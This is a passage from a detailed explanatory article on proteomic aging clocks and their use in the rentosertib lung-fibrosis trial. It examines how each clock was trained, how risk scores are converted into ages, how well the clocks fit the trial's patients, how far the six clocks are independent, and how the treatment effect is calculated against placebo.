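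The researchers trained the program to match both each person's real age and four scores they had calculated directly from proteins known to belong to each process. A further set of weights, called attention weights, determined how much each process counted in the second branch. The researchers set the starting values of these weights from studies of gene activity in fibrosis and related conditions, and penalized large changes from those values during training.

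By this description, the fibrosis scores affect the age calculation only indirectly. Both branches share the first three layers, which have to preserve information about fibrosis whether or not it helps to predict age, and the age branch can then use that information. Galkin and colleagues say they accepted lower accuracy in return for these signals. That choice is reasonable for studying how aging and fibrosis overlap but poor for telling them apart, so a fall in this clock's predicted age is especially hard to interpret when the drug is an antifibrotic.

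#### Accuracy, and a problem with the ages

Galkin and colleagues trained the clock on 55,319 UK Biobank participants and reported a mean error of 2.68 years and an R² of 0.84. They calculated these figures by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the model on four-fifths of the participants, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every participant had been in a test group. They gave no accuracy figures from any other population.

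They also compared their clock's R² of 0.84 with an R² of 0.94 for ProtAge, but 0.94 is ProtAge's correlation. Its R² is 0.88, so the gap between the clocks is 0.04 rather than 0.10.

On average, the clock overestimated the ages of people in their fifties by 2.25 years and underestimated those of people in their eighties by 4.07 years. When proteins leave some doubt about a person's age, a model does best by predicting closer to the average age. This explains the errors better than the paper's suggestion that aging becomes more varied late in life, which would produce misses in both directions. In the oldest group, the average miss was 4.08 years, almost the same as the average underestimate, so nearly all the misses were underestimates. The training method probably made the pattern worse because it measured errors relative to age, so a four-year miss counted as 8% at age 50 but only 5% at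 80.

The participants' ages are hard to explain. Galkin and colleagues give a range of 50 to 85, and more than half of their participants are 70 or over. But UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and Argentieri and colleagues found nobody older than 71 at recruitment. Judging by the age bands, the average age in Galkin's data is about 12 years higher than in Argentieri's. Some volunteers gave blood again years later, but far too few to account for the difference.

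Insilico's team probably calculated everyone's age as of about 2020 and matched it with blood taken more than a decade earlier. If so, the clock has learned to predict people's age about 12 years after they gave the sample, and it will make new patients look much too old. One referee did single out this clock for its large errors in the trial. Like the offset between serum and plasma, this mistake would mostly cancel out of the change in predicted age, but it would make the baseline age gaps meaningless.

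#### The COVID-19 check

As an outside check, the team applied the clock to 84 blood samples from healthy people and patients with moderate or severe COVID-19. The team chose COVID-19 because severe cases often lead to lung scarring and because it could not find suitable Olink data from people with IPF. After adjusting for age with linear regression, the team found that patients with severe COVID-19 had predicted ages 2.77 years higher than healthy people (p = 0.026).

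The check has several weaknesses. The samples came from the older Olink panel, which covers about half the proteins, so the team had to fill in many of the clock's inputs with averages. The team also did not know which patients had fibrosis. And a difference in predicted age between two groups is not a rate, although the paper's abstract refers to an "increased aging rate".

The 2.77 years that the clock added for COVID-19 probably reflect severe inflammation, which changes many blood proteins that the clock converts into years. A few days of acute infection are unlikely to make the whole body nearly three years older in any lasting sense. If an acute illness can raise the clock's estimate this much, relieving an illness can presumably lower it by a similar amount.

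Galkin and colleagues did not test whether a high age gap on this clock predicts death or later disease. They planned to use the rentosertib trial to check the clock in people with IPF. But one trial can't easily show both that the clock works and that the drug slows aging. Lower readings in patients taking the drug would support either conclusion only if the other were already known to be true.

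### PAOPAC

PAOPAC (Proteome-Aware Organ Proxy Proteome Aging Clock) is the newest of the four clocks and comes from Jing-Dong Han's group at Peking University. Xu, Chen and colleagues published it in April 2026 in the preprint *Proteome-aware organ proxy aging clocks*.

Like OrganAge, PAOPAC estimates the ages of organs from proteins in plasma. Its builders object to earlier organ clocks' use of the fourfold rule. A gene's activity in a tissue is measured by the number of its RNA copies there, which cells use as instructions for making protein. But the amount of protein in the tissue also depends on how fast cells make it from the RNA, how long it lasts and whether it leaves the tissue. A gene can therefore be far more active in one organ than in others without its protein being concentrated there.

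The mismatch can be large for elastin, one of ProtAge's most important proteins. Argentieri and colleagues note that elastin and collagens last a very long time in tissue, and that their abundance does not follow gene activity well. They also cite studies of mouse kidneys and hearts, and of human and monkey brains, in which age-related changes in RNA did not closely match changes in protein.

Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore also used measurements of the proteins in each organ to choose their markers. Suppose a gene is five times as active in the liver as in the lung, but the two organs contain nearly equal amounts of its protein. The fourfold rule would make it a liver marker. The protein data would cast doubt on that, because a rise in the protein's level in the blood might just as well come from the lung.

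Protein data can also mislead about where a protein is made. The liver makes albumin, the most abundant protein in blood, but blood carries it into every organ, so tissue measurements would find it everywhere. Gene activity correctly shows that the liver is the source. This is a good reason to combine the two kinds of data, as PAOPAC does.

In two outside datasets, younger predicted ages were associated with better physiological measurements. The group also found that most diseases it examined were associated with older predicted ages. The preprint's abstract gives no figures for either result or for the clock's accuracy. As with OrganAge, what a PAOPAC reading means depends on which organ's model produced it, and Zhavoronkov does not specify the organ in his replies.

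### The four clocks side by side

The four clocks use different methods, and Zhavoronkov told referees that all six in the study were "methodologically independent". But at least three of the four were trained on data from the same group of British volunteers, the participants in UK Biobank. Insilico's training set of 55,319 is about the size of UK Biobank's whole Olink collection, so it must include nearly everyone whose data trained ProtAge and OrganAge. If older people in that group share a habit or medicine that alters their blood proteins, those changes could raise the age that all three clocks predict. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among clocks trained on separate populations.

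In the table, a dash marks figures that PAOPAC's abstract does not give.

| | ProtAge | OrganAge, age-trained | ipfP3GPT | PAOPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | Argentieri and colleagues | Goeminne and colleagues | Galkin and colleagues, all at Insilico | Xu, Chen and colleagues |
| People in the training study | 45,441 in UK Biobank, aged 39–71 | About 45,000 in UK Biobank | 55,319 in UK Biobank, ages given as 50–85 | — |
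| Proteins in the model | 204 | 2,246 (earlier whole-body version) | 2,923 | — |
| Type of model | Boosted decision trees | Elastic net (linear) | Neural network with four fibrosis pathways | Organ clocks with markers chosen from gene and protein data |
| Accuracy in UK Biobank | r = 0.94, R² = 0.88 | r = 0.93 (earlier version) | R² = 0.84, mean error 2.68 years | — |
| Outside tests | China, r = 0.92; Finland, r = 0.94 | US study with 27% of the proteins, r = 0.57 and 0.56 | 84 COVID-19 and healthy samples; no accuracy given | Two datasets |
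| A high age gap goes with | Death, dementia, kidney disease and frailty | Death, heart failure, dementia and stroke | Severe COVID-19 | Most diseases examined |

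## The two clocks trained to predict risk of death

The other two clocks in the rentosertib study are PAC (proteomic aging clock) and the mortality-trained version of OrganAge. Both were also built from protein levels in UK Biobank blood samples, but they were trained on records of who had died and when.

### Why fit a clock to deaths?

A clock trained to predict age gives weight to any protein that changes with age, even one that doesn't affect health. Training a clock to predict risk of death favours a different set of proteins. Goeminne and colleagues, who built OrganAge, tested 2,923 proteins one at a time in UK Biobank. Levels of 2,329 rose or fell with age, but only 919 were associated with risk of death after adjusting for age and sex. For 892 of those 919, higher levels were associated with higher risk.

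Many of the proteins linked to death normally stay inside cells. The team proposes that dying cells release these proteins into the blood, so they can indicate tissue damage without changing much in normal aging.

Inflammation is also linked to risk of death. The 2026 study *Multimodal Ageing Biomarkers and Plasma Proteomic Signatures Associated With All‐Cause Mortality* followed Scots born in 1936 for 16 years and found that the proteins associated with higher risk were mostly involved in immunity. GDF15, WFDC2 and TIMP1 were among the most strongly associated. TIMP1 blocks enzymes that break down collagen, so scarring might affect a clock that includes it. In the same study, poor lung function, including low FVC, predicted death more strongly than any of the 11 protein-based organ clocks tested.

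### How a survival model works

Both teams used Cox regression, the standard method for relating measurements to the timing of deaths. It works with the hazard, which is the rate at which people who are still alive are dying. The model for one person is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here the x's are protein levels, the w's are their weights, and h₀(t) is a baseline hazard shared by everyone. If a protein has a weight of 0.3, one more NPX unit multiplies the risk by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

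To find the weights, the program goes through the deaths in order and compares each person who died with everyone still alive at that moment. Suppose three people have relative risks of 4, 1 and 1, and one of them dies. The probability that it would be the person with a risk of 4 is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. The program calculates this probability for each person who died and looks for weights that make the product of the probabilities as large as possible, with a penalty for large weights as in the age-trained OrganAge. People who didn't die during the study also affect the weights, because they are in the comparison group for every death.

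The shared baseline cancels out of that fraction. A Cox model can therefore show that one person's risk is four times another's, but it does not give either person's actual risk. Calculating an age requires a further step.

### PAC

In *Proteomic aging clock (PAC) predicts age‐related outcomes in middle‐aged and older adults*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) used data from 53,021 UK Biobank participants aged 39 to 70. They fitted the clock on 37,115 people, of whom 4,034 died during an average follow-up of 13.3 years. They tested it on the other 15,906, of whom 1,731 died.

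The LASSO, a version of the elastic net that penalizes only the absolute values of the coefficients, selected 128 of 2,920 proteins, along with the person's real age.

PAC is unusual among the six clocks described here because it takes age as an input. A protein that only tracks age adds nothing to such a model, so the proteins that remain in the model mostly carry information about risk that age doesn't provide. The age input also accounts for some of PAC's correlation with real age, which was 0.77 in the test group. Age rises by less than a quarter of a year during a 12-week trial, so nearly all of any change in PAC comes from the proteins.

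In the test group, each extra year of PAC age was associated with a 10% higher risk of death among people of the same real age. Adjusting for smoking, weight, deprivation and existing diseases barely changed that figure, so PAC does more than detect already diagnosed illnesses.

Kuo and colleagues also measured how often PAC gave the higher risk to whichever of two people died or fell ill sooner. PAC did better than real age alone for death, pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but not significantly better for dementia. Two older clocks based on routine blood tests were more strongly associated than PAC with some conditions, including diabetes and stroke.

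The team found similar associations in people who had none of the studied diseases at the start, which would suggest that PAC can detect risk years before diagnosis. But that analysis combined the training and test groups, so it is a weaker check than the others. Nobody had tested PAC outside UK Biobank when the paper came out, because the other large studies the team considered had used different protein assays.

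Kuo and colleagues identified 1,001 proteins whose levels were associated with the PAC age gap. The genes for these proteins were most active in lung and fat tissue. They were also disproportionately involved in epithelial–mesenchymal transition, a process in which cells that line surfaces take on some properties of the cells that make scar tissue. Most of the proteins are not inputs to the clock, but they show what kind of biology tends to accompany its readings, and the link to lung tissue and scarring is awkward for a trial in lung fibrosis.

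### The mortality-trained OrganAge

Goeminne and colleagues fitted this clock with a Cox version of the elastic net. In their earlier analysis, they trained it on 42,412 people and tested it on 10,603. Kuo's team used almost exactly the same volunteers, so the training group probably included about 4,600 deaths, and the two clocks are far from independent checks on each other.

Real age is not an input to these clocks, so training can give weight to a protein that tracks only age, because older people die more often. The whole-body version is therefore partly an age clock, and its risk scores had a correlation of 0.67 with real age in the test group.

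The mortality-trained and age-trained versions of OrganAge used data from the same people and the same assay, which makes them useful to compare. In the test group, a reading one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.27 times the risk of death on the mortality-trained version and 1.35 times on the age-trained one. The mortality-trained version also predicted heart failure, dementia and other common diseases better.

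Evidence from outside UK Biobank is thinner. In the US heart study mentioned earlier, where only 34% of this clock's proteins were available, its correlation with age was 0.41 at one visit and 0.46 at another. The team also tried a reduced version on patients with particular diseases:

- Among 384 people tested for COVID-19, the risk score was not significantly higher in those who had the virus, but it did rise with the severity of the illness.
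- The score did not distinguish 118 people with Parkinson's disease from 90 without it. Parkinson's has little effect on life expectancy.
- It was not significantly raised in sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

The first two results are what one would expect from a clock that responds to how dangerous an illness is rather than to its mere presence. The sarcoidosis result shows that the clock can miss a disease altogether.

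The team's data on medicines show how closely the score follows sickness. Of 582 medications, furosemide had the strongest association with a high score. Doctors give it for fluid build-up in heart, liver and kidney failure. Metformin, a diabetes drug that some researchers hope will slow aging, was also associated with higher scores. Both associations probably arose because the people taking the drugs were ill.

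There is some evidence that the score rises as a person ages. Among 1,006 volunteers who gave blood at three visits over roughly a decade, it rose in 976. This supports using the score to track slow change over years, but it does not show what a change over four weeks means.

### Turning a risk into an age

The conversion relies on a regularity that Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. From about age 30 until very old age, the risk of death grows by a nearly constant percentage each year:

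h(t) = a × exp(bt)

Here t is age, a sets the overall level of risk and b is the rate of growth. Suppose a person aged t has HR times the typical risk for that age, where HR stands for hazard ratio. The aim is to find the age t* at which that risk would be typical:

a × exp(bt*) = HR × a × exp(bt)

Dividing both sides by a and taking logarithms gives bt* = ln(HR) + bt, so:

t* − t = ln(HR) ÷ b

With b = 0.09 per year, someone with half the typical risk comes out ln(0.5) ÷ 0.09 = −7.7 years from their real age. The same formula turns a change in one person's risk score into a change in predicted age:

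| Risk multiplied by | Change in predicted age (b = 0.09) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.7 years |
| 0.76 | −3.0 years |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +7.7 years |
| 10 | +25.6 years |

A three-year fall on one of these clocks therefore means the predicted risk of death has dropped by about 24%. It does not show that the real risk has dropped, because both teams' evidence on survival, like ProtAge's, compares different people.

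PAC always gives its result in years. Kuo and colleagues fitted two Gompertz models of the risk of death, one using age and the 128 proteins and the other using age alone. A person's predicted age is the age at which the age-only model gives the same risk as the protein model. An older clock, PhenoAge, uses a similar method with nine routine blood measurements, according to pyaging's *phenoage* page.

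The 10% rise in risk per PAC year comes largely from this conversion. If b is 0.09, each PAC year by definition multiplies the risk by e^0.09, an increase of about 9%. The rise of about 10% in the test group shows that the risk estimates were also accurate in new people, but it doesn't make a PAC year more meaningful than a year on another clock.

The conversion also makes most people look younger than they are. In the test group, the average PAC age was 53.4, while the average real age was 56.9. This is probably because a few very ill people account for much of the death rate at any age. Suppose nine out of ten 57-year-olds have a 0.5% chance of dying within a year and the tenth has a 5% chance. The average risk is 0.95%, so the nine healthy people have about half the average risk and get a PAC age roughly seven years below their real age. An age gap of zero on PAC is therefore slightly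 worse than normal.

OrganAge's raw output is the logarithm of a relative risk, and converting it to years is optional. OmniAge leaves it as a risk unless the user asks for years, whereas ClawBio's *Proteomics Clock* converts it by default. ClawBio lists constants that it attributes to the OrganAge team: a slope b of 0.0898, an intercept of −9.946 (the logarithm of a) and an average log hazard of −4.802. Rearranging Gompertz's law gives:

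predicted age = (relative log risk − 4.802 + 9.946) ÷ 0.0898

Someone of average risk has a relative log risk of 0 and gets a predicted age of 57.3, close to the volunteers' actual average age. The formula printed on ClawBio's page puts the intercept outside the division, which gives the wrong average age. This error would shift every predicted age by the same amount, so it would not affect measured changes in predicted age.

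Confusing log risk with years would be a more serious mistake. A fall of 0.27 in log risk is a fall of three years, but a reader who took 0.27 as years would think almost nothing had happened. The rentosertib team probably converted the output to years, since a referee of an early draft quoted the clocks' errors in years. Zhavoronkov does not give the conversion constants in his replies. The choice of constants changes the result somewhat. With a slope of 0.085, which fits recent death rates for American men, halving the risk takes off 8.2 years instead of 7.7.

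### Two kinds of year

A three-year fall on an age-trained clock means that a patient's proteins have come to resemble those of people three years younger, while the same fall on a mortality-trained clock means that the patient's predicted risk of death has dropped to the level typical of people three years younger. The two kinds of clock can correctly give different ages for the same person. For example, a heavy smoker of 60 could have proteins typical of a 60-year-old but the risk of death of a 70-year-old.

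Clocks trained to predict mortality can agree poorly with clocks trained to predict age. Kuo and colleagues compared PAC with two clocks built on routine blood tests, PhenoAge and BioAge, after removing the effect of real age from each. PAC's correlation was 0.37 with PhenoAge, which was trained to predict mortality, and only 0.07 with BioAge, which was trained to predict age. People who looked old for their age on PAC were hardly more likely than anyone else to look old for their age on BioAge.

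The clocks also differ in scale. ProtAge's age gaps have a standard deviation of about three years. If the mortality-trained OrganAge's risk scores are well calibrated, its hazard ratio of 2.27 per standard deviation implies a standard deviation of roughly nine years (ln(2.27) ÷ 0.0898). A three-year shift is therefore large on ProtAge but modest on OrganAge.

For these reasons, averaging the two kinds of result would be misleading. If a drug lowered an age-trained clock by one year and halved the risk on a mortality-trained one, the average would be a fall of about 4.4 years. That number would not measure either the patient's proteins or risk, and most of it would come from the clock with the wider scale.

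### What a fatal lung disease does to the reading

Gompertz's law gives a rough estimate of how far IPF should raise a mortality-trained clock's age estimate above a patient's real age. With OrganAge's constants, a typical 67-year-old in UK Biobank has about a 2% risk of dying within a year. IPF's median survival of three to four years implies a yearly hazard of around 20%, ten times as high. By the table above, a clock that captured this risk perfectly would give a 67-year-old with IPF an age of about 93.

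Actual readings could well be lower, because the trial enrolled only patients in stable condition and blood proteins may not reflect all of the danger from scarred lungs. But a predicted age of 85 or 90 would be roughly right for a clock built to predict survival.

The same arithmetic shows how far an effective lung drug could lower predicted age without affecting aging. The 20% hazard can be split into 2% from everything that normally kills people of 67 and 18% from IPF. If a drug halves the IPF part, the total falls to 11%, or 0.55 times what it was, and predicted age drops by 6.6 years, while the 2% that reflects ordinary aging stays the same. To lower predicted age by three years, the drug would need to cut the IPF part by only about a quarter.

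If these clocks were only tracking lung disease, the largest fall should have been in the group on 60 mg once daily, whose FVC improved most. In a reply about an early draft, Zhavoronkov wrote that the mortality-trained clocks did not detect an effect in that group. The clocks may be insensitive to the improvement that FVC measures, or the groups of around ten patients each may have been too small to show it.

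## How well the clocks fitted these patients

To compare the drug with placebo, the team needed usable readings from six models. At least five were trained on data from British volunteers, few of whom had lung disease. One of the referees' main worries was how well those models suited 42 Chinese patients with IPF.

### From protein levels to a predicted age

All six models ran through proteoclock, which Zhavoronkov described to the referees as "a unified interface". Such a program first has to match protein names. The spelling can vary between files (HLA-E in one may be HLA_E in another), and genes occasionally get new names. When a match fails, the program treats the protein as missing even though the laboratory measured it, and nobody will notice unless the program prints a warning.

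Other proteins really are missing from the trial's dataset. It has 2,841 proteins and ipfP3GPT takes 2,923 as inputs, so at least 82 of that clock's inputs had no value. If the other clocks lost inputs in the same proportion, ProtAge lacked about six of its 204 proteins, PAC about four of its 128, and OrganAge about 63 of the 2,246 in its earlier whole-body version.

Galkin and colleagues fill in a missing protein with an average value, while ClawBio's tool for OrganAge, which is separate from proteoclock, gives it a weight of zero. In the invented three-protein clock, protein B contributes 12 years to a predicted age of 71. Giving it a weight of zero lowers the prediction to 59. Using an average level of 3.8 instead of the patient's true 4.0 gives 70.4. With either method, the change between visits is still −3 years, because the same substitute is used at both visits. But if the drug had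 also altered protein B, the clock would not have measured that part of its effect.

The program also has to convert NPX values to the scale of each model's training data, because NPX is a relative unit and two projects can get different values from the same blood. One way is to subtract each protein's average within the trial, but this can also remove the effect of a disease that all the patients share. If IPF raises a protein by one unit in every patient, the subtraction removes the whole rise. With every protein adjusted this way, a linear clock would give these patients an average age of about 57, the average in UK Biobank, although their real average is 67.

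Argentieri and colleagues similarly rescaled ProtAge's inputs within each cohort, but this is much safer in a broad sample of adults than in a group of IPF patients. However, Zhavoronkov told the referees that the mortality-trained clocks estimated ages well above these patients' real ages. If so, the team probably did not centre those clocks' inputs within the trial.

### The baseline errors

One referee of an early draft pressed Zhavoronkov about baseline errors of 5.4 to 16.2 years, "especially for the Galkin clock", meaning ipfP3GPT. These are root mean squared errors. To calculate one, researchers square each person's error, average the squares and take the square root. The result combines two kinds of error:

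(root mean squared error)² = (average error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

An error of 16.2 years could therefore come from a clock that makes everyone look 16 years too old, give or take 2.5 years, which would still be quite usable for measuring change. It could also come from a clock that is right on average but misses individuals by 16 years in either direction, in which case its estimates would be barely related to age. The referee's figures are consistent with either clock.

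The lower figure is less alarming than it looks. ProtAge's correlation with age was almost as high in China and Finland as in Britain, but ages varied more in those two groups, which flatters a correlation. Multiplying the standard deviation of ages by √(1 − R²) gives the typical error in years:

| Group | Standard deviation of ages | R² | Implied error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 8.2 years | 0.88 | 2.8 years |
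| China Kadoorie Biobank | 12 years | 0.82 | 5.1 years |
| FinnGen | 15 years | 0.87 | 5.4 years |

ProtAge has an error of 5.4 years in mostly healthy Finns. The best-fitting clock in the trial was therefore about as accurate as a good clock is outside the population it was trained on, and its errors need not be due to the disease.

The upper figure is bad. If the patients' ages had a standard deviation of seven years, predicting an age of 67 for everyone, without using any blood data, would give an error of seven years.

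A second referee objected that the clocks correlated poorly with the patients' real ages, which "undermines confidence" in using them to detect a reversal of aging. Zhavoronkov replied that the age-trained clocks had done much better than the mortality-trained ones, and that ProtAge came closest to what the team expected. He attributed the mortality-trained clocks' poor correlation to the severity of the disease, which should raise their readings.

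Illness explains high readings better than it explains a poor correlation with real age. If the disease added 20 years to every patient's reading, the correlation would not change. Illness weakens the correlation only if the number of years it adds varies between patients regardless of their age, such as 5 years for one and 35 for another. This may well be true, since some patients were much sicker than others, but random error would have the same effect. One way to tell them apart would be for someone with access to the deposited data, which include FVC, to check whether the patients with the highest age gaps at baseline also had the lowest FVC.

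Some of the weakness in the correlation with age would appear even in healthy people. The mortality-trained OrganAge had a correlation of only 0.67 with age in UK Biobank. If the standard deviation of age were six years instead of 8.2 and the clock's scatter stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.55. In a sample of 42 people, chance alone could put it anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

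Zhavoronkov's explanation also changed during the review. In the early reply, he said the mortality-trained clocks "appropriately" gave sick people high ages. In a later one, he suggested that these clocks agreed less with the age-trained clocks because they were "encountering difficulty in settings of high disease burden". Both explanations could be partly true. A fall in predicted age is probably good news if the clocks correctly measure how ill the patients are, but it is hard to interpret if severe illness makes the clocks less reliable.

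A third referee called the defence of the mortality-trained clocks reasonable but thought it missed the larger problem. The referee asked how anyone could be confident that a change reflects aging rather than the disease when clocks perform so unevenly in a group of patients.

### Constant errors and compressed scales

A constant error, such as reading ten years too high at every visit, doesn't affect how well a clock measures change, but a clock with a compressed scale makes the change look smaller than it is.

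Galkin and colleagues published enough about ipfP3GPT's errors to estimate its compression. In the table, the last column shows how much the average prediction rises for each extra year of age, counting from the middle of one age band to the middle of the next:

| Age band | Average error | Predicted years per real year, from the band below |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | +2.25 | |
| 60–69 | +0.19 | 0.8 |
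| 70–79 | −0.84 | 0.9 |
| 80 and over | −4.07 | 0.6 |

If a drug gave patients the protein levels typical of people four years younger, this clock would show a fall of about 3.6 years in patients around 70 but only 2.4 years in those around 80. Subtracting the placebo group's change would not correct this, because the clock understates changes in both groups in the same way.

A uniformly compressed scale shrinks the drug's effect and the random variation between patients by the same proportion, so it does not change the result of a significance test or make a false effect look real. But it understates the size of the effect in years. Rescaling proteins within a small trial can instead stretch the scale and exaggerate a change. A shift of "three years" on one of these clocks is therefore less exact than it sounds, even when the shift is real.

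ProtAge may also compress older patients' estimated ages, because its decision trees cannot extrapolate much beyond age 71. Many of the trial's patients were probably near or past that limit, and their illness would have pushed their estimates further toward it. If a patient's proteins resembled those of an 80-year-old, ProtAge might estimate an age of 70 both at baseline and after a real improvement. It would therefore tend to understate the drug's effect in these patients.

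#### Are ipfP3GPT's training ages right?

Insilico's team may have trained ipfP3GPT on volunteers' ages in about 2020 instead of their ages when they gave blood. The published range of 50 to 85 fits this explanation, since a volunteer aged 40 in 2010 would have been 50 by 2020, and one aged 70 in 2006 would have been 84. Galkin and colleagues do not say how they assigned ages, so this is an inference.

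If it is correct, it would cause more than a constant error. The model would have learned to associate the blood of a typical 67-year-old with an age of about 79. Because it underestimates by two or three years at that age, it would put a healthy 67-year-old at about 76, some nine years too old. If the 16.2 years in the early draft was this clock's error, this would account for about a third of the squared error. Illness, the use of serum instead of plasma, and random scatter would then have to explain an error of 13 years.

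The mistake would also put the trial's patients in the wrong part of the table. At 67, they should be in the range where the clock registers about 0.9 years per real year. If the model treats them as 79, they are close to the range where it registers only 0.6. A before-and-after comparison would cancel out the nine years but would still be affected by the extra compression.

Illness could raise the readings just as a labelling mistake would, so the trial data are not enough to tell the two apart. Running the clock on healthy people whose age at the blood draw is known would quickly do so.

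### From British volunteers to Chinese patients

The trial differed in several ways from UK Biobank, whose data were used to build the clock. The trial's patients were Chinese, about ten years older on average and seriously ill, and their samples were serum. About half of those enrolled were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone.

Of these differences, nationality seems the least worrying, at least for ProtAge. Argentieri and colleagues tested it in ten regions of China, from rural Gansu to the tropical city of Haikou, and found similar distributions of age gaps in all of them. The distributions were also similar across ethnic groups within UK Biobank, although only about 2% of those participants were Asian.

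There is less evidence from China than the number of papers suggests. In *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations*, Wang and colleagues report a "cross-cohort" correlation of 0.98 in China for their clocks, which were trained on British data. But they almost certainly tested the same Chinese people as the ProtAge paper, because both samples have 3,977 people and the two papers share several authors. The rentosertib study also didn't use any of Wang and colleagues' clocks among its six, so we can infer little about OrganAge, PAC or ipfP3GPT from their success.

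Clocks trained on Chinese people now exist too. *Proteomic organ-specific signatures, ageing traits, disease risks and genetic architecture*, a 2026 study, used data from about 4,000 participants in the China Kadoorie Biobank to build clocks for 18 organs and an overall clock. Their predicted ages were strongly related to real age. Running such a clock on the rentosertib samples would rule out nationality as an explanation for poor fit, but the patients' disease could still explain it.

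The patients' disease, IPF, is the bigger obstacle to a good fit. Junhao Wen, who built organ clocks from UK Biobank data, lists illness in the training group among the factors that affect how well a clock works in other people. IPF is rare, so the training data for a general-population clock include very few cases. When scarring raises a protein's level in an IPF patient, the clock can only score that level as it would in a volunteer who has it for another reason, such as being older.

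The first referee suggested testing the clocks in people with another age-related lung disease, such as COPD. Zhavoronkov answered that suitable data were rare, because existing studies of lung disease and antifibrotic drugs had used much smaller protein panels, other methods or, in one case, cultured cancer cells. The team also could not collect samples from healthy Chinese people, which he said might take years to organize. As a result, nobody has shown how these clocks behave in IPF patients who are getting worse or better, except in this trial.

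### How independent are the six clocks?

Much of the public case for the result rests on the clocks' agreement. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, writes that the clocks have "six different research pedigrees", but adds that convergence is not proof. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, told The Next Web that the agreement convinced him more than the size of the effect did, "because these models share neither their features nor their training data".

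ProtAge, PAC, ipfP3GPT and both versions of OrganAge were all trained on UK Biobank data, largely from the same blood samples, so Levitt is wrong about the training data. Five groups built the six clocks, not six independent groups as he said, because one laboratory built both versions of OrganAge. ProtAge's lead author was also a co-author on the OrganAge paper.

Levitt is also mostly wrong about the features. ipfP3GPT uses every protein on the panel, so it includes all the Olink inputs used by the other clocks. The earlier whole-body OrganAge uses 77% of the panel, so it would include about 157 of ProtAge's 204 proteins even if those had been picked at random. Levitt's description is closest to true for ProtAge and PAC, which would share only about nine proteins by chance. The actual overlap is probably higher, because both teams were looking for proteins linked to aging or its consequences.

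The clocks' shared inputs matter most when the drug acts on one of them. The Rundown reports that LTBP2, a protein associated with fibrosis, influences all six clocks. If rentosertib lowers LTBP2 by reducing scarring in the lungs, and all six clocks associate high LTBP2 with age or death, then all six readings will fall together. The clocks would really agree, but their agreement would reflect a change in the lungs rather than in the patient's overall biological age.

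LTBP2 is unlikely to produce the whole shift by itself. The Rundown does not give LTBP2's weight in each clock, but a model with hundreds of inputs rarely depends on just one. If the weight were one year per NPX unit, even halving the protein would lower the predicted age by only one year. The greater concern is that LTBP2 may be one of many proteins that change with fibrosis and are also inputs to several clocks. The first referee named two other possible examples, COL1A1 and MMP7, both established markers of IPF.

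#### What the correlations show

The peer review file describes the correlations between clocks only in words. Zhavoronkov wrote that most pairs of clocks were highly correlated, except when one clock predicts age and the other predicts mortality, and that even those correlations were positive. He presented this as a strength, because some pairs of older clocks based on DNA methylation are negatively correlated. The third referee saw "substantial redundancy" in the same results and asked how many independent tests the study had made.

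A standard formula shows what is at stake. If n clocks are equally noisy and have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) unrelated clocks. For six clocks:

| Average correlation | Equivalent number of unrelated clocks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

This formula should use the correlations between the clocks' changes, which may be lower than the correlations at baseline. Two age-trained clocks agree at baseline partly because both give higher readings for a 75-year-old than for a 55-year-old. If each correlates at 0.93 with real age and their errors are unrelated, they will correlate at 0.86 with each other. Over 12 weeks everyone ages by the same small amount, so that source of agreement disappears. The referee's point about redundancy is plausible, but baseline correlations cannot show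 how redundant the clocks' changes are. The team responded with a permutation test, which can account for the overlap when estimating how often chance would produce so many positive results.

No such test can account for a cause that the clocks share. Six clocks calculated from the same blood sample will all respond to an infection, a delay in processing or a drop in fibrosis, however different their mathematics. Macdonald-Dunlop, Taba and colleagues (2022) compared 15 clocks in about 1,000 people in *A catalogue of omics biological ageing clocks reveals substantial commonality* and found that they had much in common.

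Aging clocks are not interchangeable. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases*, a comparison in two European cohorts, found that some protein clocks are more closely related to body mass index than others, and that those clocks are also more strongly associated with type 2 diabetes. Using six clocks protects against a flaw in any one of them, such as a badly chosen threshold in ProtAge or the doubtful ages behind ipfP3GPT. In this trial, agreement between an age-trained clock and a mortality-trained one is stronger evidence than agreement between two age-trained clocks, because the age-trained and mortality-trained clocks gave the least similar readings to begin with.

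## Calculating the change and testing it against placebo

Two subtractions turn the clocks' predicted ages into an estimate of the drug's effect. It is harder to tell whether that effect is too large to be due to chance, because each group has only about 11 people and there are 54 results to choose from.

### Two subtractions

The first subtraction is within each patient, and the second is between groups:

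change = predicted age at a later visit − the same patient's predicted age at baseline

treatment effect = average change on the drug − average change on placebo

The table applies them to invented readings from one clock for six patients:

| Patient | Group | Baseline | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drug | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| B | Drug | 81 | 80 | −1 |
| C | Drug | 69 | 65 | −4 |
| D | Placebo | 72 | 73 | +1 |
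| E | Placebo | 78 | 77 | −1 |
| F | Placebo | 66 | 69 | +3 |

The average change is −3 years on the drug and +1 year on placebo, so the treatment effect is −3 − 1 = −4 years.

Comparing the groups' average readings at week 4 alone would have given a much smaller difference, only 1.3 years (71.7 versus 73), because the treated patients happened to start with older readings. Subtracting each patient's baseline removes this initial difference, along with anything else that shifts a person's reading by the same amount every time, such as an inherited tendency to make more of some protein.

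Subtracting the placebo group's average change removes whatever affects both groups equally between visits. If a laboratory batch error had added two years to every week 4 reading, the average changes would have been −1 year with rentosertib and +3 years with placebo, and the effect would still be −4 years. The subtraction also removes the expected course of the disease over those weeks. If the groups started out alike, it removes regression to the mean as well, in which people with an unusually high reading tend to have a more ordinary one next time.

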